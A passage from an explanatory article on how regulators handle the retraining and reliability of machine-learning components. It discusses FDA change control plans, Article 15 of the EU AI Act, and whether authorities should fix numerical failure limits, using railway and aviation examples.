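Retraining creates another problem, because an authorisation applies to the version that the FDA reviewed. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, describes three parts:

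1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the eye program for a new camera.
2. A protocol that fixes the data, the training method, the tests and the results that the new version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, or the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan, the usual rules apply.

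This is a sensible way to handle the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between retrained copies of a network for detecting eye disease, as long as the manufacturer tests each new version on fresh images.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Manufacturers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups, and protect it against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

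The article doesn't define "appropriate". A manufacturer could declare a certified accuracy for a stated perturbation set, an average error rate on a test set, or both. Levy and Perl point out that neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for these standards. The Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards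 were late.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the train detector, aircraft or cars. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each of these sectors. EASA proposed such rules for aviation in November 2025.

### Should authorities fix a failure rate?

Levy and Perl argue that an authority should publish an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions before a developer tests its system. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which is a public decision about how much danger to accept in exchange for mobility. Engineers can measure a failure rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

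A published limit also makes the claim testable. If a manufacturer says that its detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, anyone with a fresh sample can test that figure, whereas if it says only that it followed a careful process, an outsider can check only the paperwork. Levy and Perl add that many manufacturers assess their own products under the AI Act, so a result that others can reproduce is especially valuable.

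They would let authorities divide a limit between conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If 3% of obstacles appear in fog, a railway could allow misses of 2% in fog and 0.04% elsewhere:

0.03 × 2% + 0.97 × 0.04% = 0.099%.

The total stays within 0.1%, and everyone can see how much more dangerous fog is. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the authority's choices are subjective, and that if it chose conditions badly, the certificate would cover the wrong thing.

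The AI Act doesn't specify an acceptable risk, but some sectors have had numerical limits for years, so the claim that no major framework specifies one goes too far. Under EU railway rules, if a technical fault could directly kill many people, engineers need not reduce its risk further if it occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people, the limit is once in 10 million hours, the same rate that Gleirscher and colleagues took as tolerable for obstacle detection.

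Levy and Perl base their proposal mainly on aviation, which supports only half of it. Aviation regulators set numerical failure limits for critical functions, but they assess the software in those functions by how it was developed. Levy and Perl would apply the numerical limit to the learned model itself, and the tools they recommend can't support a claim that strict.

The best argument for judging the whole safety case is that a component's failure rate means little without the system around it. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 is far too unreliable for a train that depends on it alone. A better system could pair a detector that misses 1 in 100 with a radar that has the same miss rate, because if they fail independently, both will miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. A fixed limit that only the first detector met would reject this better system. A safety case can also cover speed limits,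 runtime monitors and verified fallbacks, and it can address hazards that nobody knows how to quantify. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply such arguments to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway, and use them to identify failures specific to learned components.

People can write a persuasive safety argument for an unsafe product. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A failure is harder to explain away when a test has a fixed limit, provided that the manufacturer can't choose the limit or the test data.

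Which rule is better depends on whether anyone can test the required failure rate. Requiring a rate of one in a billion for a learned model would push manufacturers towards extrapolations like the normal curve in RoMA, which look precise but prove little. A fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 can be checked with a few thousand good tests, and it gives the safety case a claim that those tests could disprove. A railway authority could therefore set the limit for the train as a whole and let the manufacturer divide it between the detector, the radar and the brakes. An independent laboratory would then test each part on obstacles that the manufacturer has never seen, and test the detector and radar together in case they miss the same obstacles.
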